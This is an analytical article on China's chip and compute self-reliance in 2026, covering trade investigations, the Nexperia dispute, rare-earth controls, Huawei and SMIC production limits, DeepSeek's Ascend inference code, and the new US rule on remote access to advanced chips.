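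MOFCOM opened the two chip cases of 2025 on 13 September, the day before trade talks with the United States began in Madrid. The anti-discrimination case covered US policy, including the export controls. The anti-dumping case covered common analog chips, which handle signals such as voltage and temperature. American companies such as Texas Instruments sell many of these chips in China, and Chinese manufacturers also make them, so duties would have hurt an American industry at modest cost to China. After the two countries reached a truce, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including the anti-dumping case. The timing and the settlement suggest that China opened both cases at least partly to gain leverage in the talks, even if the dumping complaint had merit.

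The 2026 trade barrier cases come closest to the subject of Order 834. They cover US bans on high-tech exports to China, among other practices, and MOFCOM has extended the investigations to 27 December, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026).

China has applied more pressure by withholding goods. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech bought between 2018 and 2020, makes simple components that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, citing governance concerns and risks to Europe's supply. In early October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting components. Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. China then began to exempt components for civilian use, and in November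 the Dutch government suspended its order. The shortage had given Dutch ministers a strong reason to suspend the order, though they called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

The export ban did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech. An Amsterdam court had separately suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder as a Nexperia director and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and other defendants in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan, alleging that they had carried out or helped enforce Dutch "discriminatory restrictive measures", China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports. The phrase comes from China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which already lets Chinese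 companies sue over such conduct.

*商务部回应推动解决安世半导体问题进展* (王 and 谢, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in July to encourage the companies to settle by consultation. But in August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. In November, Nexperia filed a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech and others had built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies the allegation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

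A week later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China and not to enforce a recent Chinese court order, or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no effect in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). People who work for Nexperia in both countries could therefore face much the same conflict as the imaginary toolmaker, even without Order 834.

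Rare earths have given China its greatest leverage. These 17 metals go into strong magnets, and chipmakers use one of them, yttrium, in coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including yttrium. Carmakers abroad halted some production lines within weeks, and access to rare earths became part of the settlement over chip design software.

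In October 2025, China announced broader controls that covered five more metals and, much like the US foreign direct product rule, some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. China would have reviewed applications case by case if the metals were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these controls for a year after Xi met President Trump in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). But the April 2025 licensing requirement remains in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)).

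China has also suspended a separate December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in some specialized chips. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, while a ban on exports to American military users continues. The short extensions let China keep both the truce and its leverage during trade talks.

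On 5 August 2026 China could have used Order 834 to retaliate against the United States but chose other laws. The United States had restricted Chinese telecoms and other equipment and added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced labor list. China's response included tighter reviews of drone exports to the United States, a ban on dealings with seven US entities, and its first national security investigation into foreign trade (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). The investigation relies on Article 41 of the Foreign Trade Law and should end within 12 months, although MOFCOM can extend it (冯, *商务部：对相关进口打印复印办公设备发起对外贸易国家安全立案调查*, 2026).

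The investigation covers printers and copiers, but its criteria would also suit chips. Investigators will consider how much China relies on foreign suppliers and whether domestic industry can meet the country's needs. China could use a similar case to support limits on foreign AI chips without accusing their makers of cutting off supplies.

China may soon have another occasion to retaliate. On 17 November, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures over a new US rule on remote access to advanced chips but did not name the law it would use, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

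### Gap-filling law or deterrent to lawful business?

The Ministry of Justice describes Order 834 as a defensive measure that fills a legal gap. In the official explanation that Zhong Lun translated, the ministry acknowledges that China already had laws on emergencies, export controls and countermeasures, but argues that it had none dedicated to industrial and supply chains. It also notes that other countries have passed supply chain laws and says the regulation focuses on key areas.

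This account is more convincing for stockpiles and monitoring than for retaliation. Before the new rules, China could already blacklist companies, restrict exports and punish those who carried out foreign sanctions. The rules add a formal way for Chinese companies to complain and a broad definition of harm. They also give foreign companies some notice of the procedure, which is an improvement on the unpublished guidance China has used to steer chip purchases.

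Critics worry most about companies that want to rely less on China. Zhong Lun warns that if a multinational moves a production line from China to Southeast Asia, officials might treat the move as an interruption of normal transactions. The regulation encourages businesses to diversify their suppliers, and an orderly move that honors existing contracts should not count as a violation. But a company cannot be sure of this while the main terms remain undefined, so it may keep a Chinese supplier longer than it otherwise would. Outsiders would struggle to detect such decisions.

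The other concern is that Article 13 could restrict supplier audits. Western laws increasingly require companies to check their suppliers for forced labor and other abuses, and Zhong Lun describes the article as a ban on unauthorized investigations. The firm's own translation is narrower. In that version, authorities can act against people who break existing Chinese laws or rules while collecting supply chain information, so an audit that complies with them should remain legal. But China's laws on state secrets and data are broad, and an auditor may not know in advance which facts about a chip factory those laws protect.

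The August countermeasures give companies more reason for caution. The seven US entities they target include Altana Technologies, which maps supply chains, and the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group whose labor standards many electronics companies use. MOFCOM accused both of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang and did not cite Article 13. Even so, a Chinese chip packaging plant can no longer cooperate with the alliance on an audit, even one that a foreign customer requires.

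## Has China become less dependent on foreign chips and compute?

China depends less on foreign chips than it did, but it is far from independent. When TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020, no factory in China could take over the most advanced ones. If foreign countries cut off all supplies in late 2026, Chinese factories could probably keep making AI chips, but they would make fewer, and the chips would be about four years behind Nvidia's.

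*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full report by their research group, Epoch AI, sorts Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the source of their memory, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power Huawei could still produce if foreign supplies were cut off. Of about 1.5 million chips in 2026, some 750,000 use ordinary low-power memory that a Chinese company could supply, and 240,000 use fast, stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. The other 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or, on the report's assumptions, smuggled. Without foreign HBM, Huawei would keep about two thirds of its chips and a little under 60 percent of their computing power. The loss could grow over time, because Huawei's suppliers also rely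 on foreign machines.

### From design to software

| Link | Chinese position | Main foreign dependence | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | About half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 | American design software | A forecast from December 2025 |
| Advanced manufacturing | About 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026 | Foreign tools, parts and repairs | An outside estimate from 2025 |
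| Lithography and other tools | No Chinese machine for the finest circuits in commercial production | Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers | Solid for today, speculative about when this will change |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026 | South Korean memory | A model with many assumptions, weakest on smuggling |
| Software | Huawei's software runs leading Chinese models | Code written for Nvidia chips | Mostly company statements, with no reliable market share |

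Market share overstates China's progress in chip design. The table's forecast is from the research firm TrendForce. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to roughly 8 percent in the coming years. But the Chinese share rises whenever Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia out, even if Chinese chips get no better. Chips also count as Chinese even when their main parts are foreign. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

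Huawei's Ascend 950 relies much more than its predecessor on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The chip has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. SMIC seems to have enough production capacity for Huawei's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies, which is well within SMIC's capacity for advanced chips.

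The difficulty is quality. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Larger dies could make up some of the difference, but they are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory where 70 percent of small phone chips work would find that only 12 percent of dies of the largest size do. Huawei shrank the two dies in its AI chip from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, which by the same arithmetic would double the share that work.

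SMIC's process is behind because the company cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC uses older lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's existing foreign machines also need parts and maintenance, so a long cutoff could reduce even the output that looks fully domestic.

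Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits, and plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Most of the machines that bond the layers are also foreign, though US rules do not yet restrict them. Besi, a Dutch supplier, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Until Chinese bonding machines work at scale, stacking will still leave Huawei dependent on foreign equipment.

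High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, partly because Nvidia's chips will get much more computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

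The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has already changed Huawei's chip designs. To answer a question, a chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires constant access to memory. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 with cheaper, slower memory for the first stage and reserves its HBM for another version, the 950DT, which suits the second.

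Software creates a different kind of dependence. Withdrawing CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would not stop Huawei's chips from working, because they run Huawei's own equivalent, CANN. But developers who have written for CUDA for years must adapt their code, and another Epoch AI analysis describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone and poorly documented. Adapting code is easier for running a finished model than for training a new one.

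### Running models and training them

A company can split the work of running a model into separate requests, but training is a single calculation across thousands of chips. The chips must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection or a software fault can hold up all of them.

China has made the most progress in running models. In early December 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company said the chips already handle substantial live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds.

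Much of the speed comes from caching. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in China's official science newspaper 科技日报, reports that DeepSeek could reuse earlier results for 97.2 percent of the input. That would leave fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request. Caching is normal practice and the service is real, but the figures show little about how the chips would perform on long prompts with no cached results. Neither article gives the share of DeepSeek's traffic that still runs on Nvidia chips, which the published code also supports.

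DeepSeek apparently intends to go much further. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, if Huawei can make them in time. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek would use the chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them.

Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei said its processors were used in some of the training of DeepSeek's later V4 model, released in April 2026, but Quartz (2026) noted that their share of the work was unknown.

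Some sources make stronger claims for Chinese chips in training. A team that included Huawei researchers used the Ascend 910C to post-train, or refine, a version of DeepSeek's V4, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Huawei also says it did all the pretraining, the long first stage, for a 505-billion-parameter model on its older 910B chips. If others can validate this, it would be a first for an open model of that size, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). So China can probably train large models without Nvidia, but it has not yet shown that it can train the best ones this way at a tolerable speed and cost.

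### How much compute China has

Chip production does not show how much computing power is in use. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied this at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building in satellite images, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and used this to calculate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings.

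The estimate was about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The chips aren't visible to satellites, and the 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. But even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

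Nearly all the chips at Horinger are 910Cs, the model that had Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory in the teardown. Huawei therefore probably built one of China's largest showcases for domestic compute with parts it can no longer legally buy.

One site is not representative of a whole country, especially since China may spread its chips over more places. National figures are rougher. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China held roughly 15 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with about 70 percent for the United States. The official total does not show how much of the capacity came from Nvidia chips.

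### Rented compute and the November rule

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. US rules restricted shipping the chips to China but set no general limit on using them over the internet. In October ServerNews, a Russian trade site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power than Huawei will produce all year. This figure may be wrong because cloud companies do not publish the numbers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says the companies do not appear to give them to the US government either.

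On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought in a rule to close this route. The department says it aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

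The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, a tiny number for a company training a large model. Operators must also add up the capacity of linked data centers, which makes it harder to split a Chinese customer's work among several sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned users.

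The best-known company at risk is Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused it of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably for training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. It usually releases a major model every six months but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

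That forecast is for the worst case, and Washington may grant some licenses. But renting, which met China's demand for compute for years, never made the supply secure, because the foreign data centers all needed chips subject to American export law. Renting may also have let developers put off the harder work of moving to Chinese chips.

### What substitution costs

Buyers of Chinese chips pay more for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and at those prices the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. The two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, so the extra cost is much smaller for some of the work of running a model. Huawei also links thousands of chips into a single system to make up for the lower performance of each chip. These systems need more switches, optical cables,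 power and floor space, and they have more parts that can fail.

Even buyers with enough money cannot always get domestic chips. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Buying domestic chips conflicts most directly with developing AI quickly when supply is this short. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By restricting imports, Beijing is giving up some of that computing power to make its future supply safer.

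Duplicated investment is harder to measure. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip factory with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan, collapsed around 2020 without going into production. In AI chips, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all expanding alongside Huawei, and developers may have to adapt their models to each design. Some duplication is necessary to have the backups Xi asked for. But China's backups are mostly in chip design, and the designers compete for the same memory from CXMT and rely heavily on SMIC to make their chips, so another designer would add little security if either company ran into trouble.

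Supporters of substitution reply with the infant-industry argument that suppliers need customers to improve. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute that advises on industrial policy, told 科技日报 that AI developers can now report problems from live services to chipmakers in time to influence the next design. Zhong also argued that moving everyday work to Chinese chips frees the best chips for research. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) notes that Ascend's developers long had to do the adaptation themselves and faced high barriers and slow returns. By open-sourcing its inference code, DeepSeek has now made some of that work available to other companies for free.

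This argument is strong for software, where a demanding customer like DeepSeek finds faults that a laboratory would miss. It also applies to memory makers, which need some assurance of orders before they build factories. It is weaker for short-term output. Huawei already has more customers than chips, so forcing another company to order from it will not produce more chips this year, and that company learns nothing about Ascend while it waits.

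### Did US controls speed up or slow down China?

Supporters and critics of the US export controls often use the same facts. Critics say the controls created a market for Huawei. Chinese developers had relied "almost exclusively" on Nvidia's CUDA software, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Chinese government website, and they had little reason to change while they could buy Nvidia's chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, describes how the use of Chinese chips spread from running popular models to training. It also describes models that need less computing power. CXMT's rapid expansion in high-bandwidth memory also followed the US ban on selling that memory to China.

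The timing is consistent with the export controls being responsible, but does not prove it. China's chip policy predates the controls, and Beijing itself has since restricted Nvidia's sales. Some of the growth in Huawei's output also came from foreign parts, including about $500 million of TSMC wafers that Epoch AI says Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo.

Supporters of the controls can point to physical limits. SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, Huawei is short of memory, and Moonshot reportedly expects to release models half as often without foreign compute. This evidence is more direct because it links each shortage to a specific restriction. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete but have not stopped it.

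Both sides can be right, because the controls have different effects. Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese designers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory make it harder to supply those customers. The chip restrictions probably sped up Chinese self-reliance and the others slowed it, while both reduced the total computing power available to Chinese AI companies. China can therefore get a larger share of its chips from domestic suppliers and still develop AI more slowly than it would have without the controls.

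The controls' effect on Chinese models is the hardest to judge. Critics argue that the controls failed because Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. But Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that impressed Silicon Valley in July, is poor evidence for that if Kratsios is right that the company had export-restricted Nvidia chips and trained K3 on the outputs of an American model. Moonshot's next releases will be a better test if the November rule actually cuts off its rented chips.
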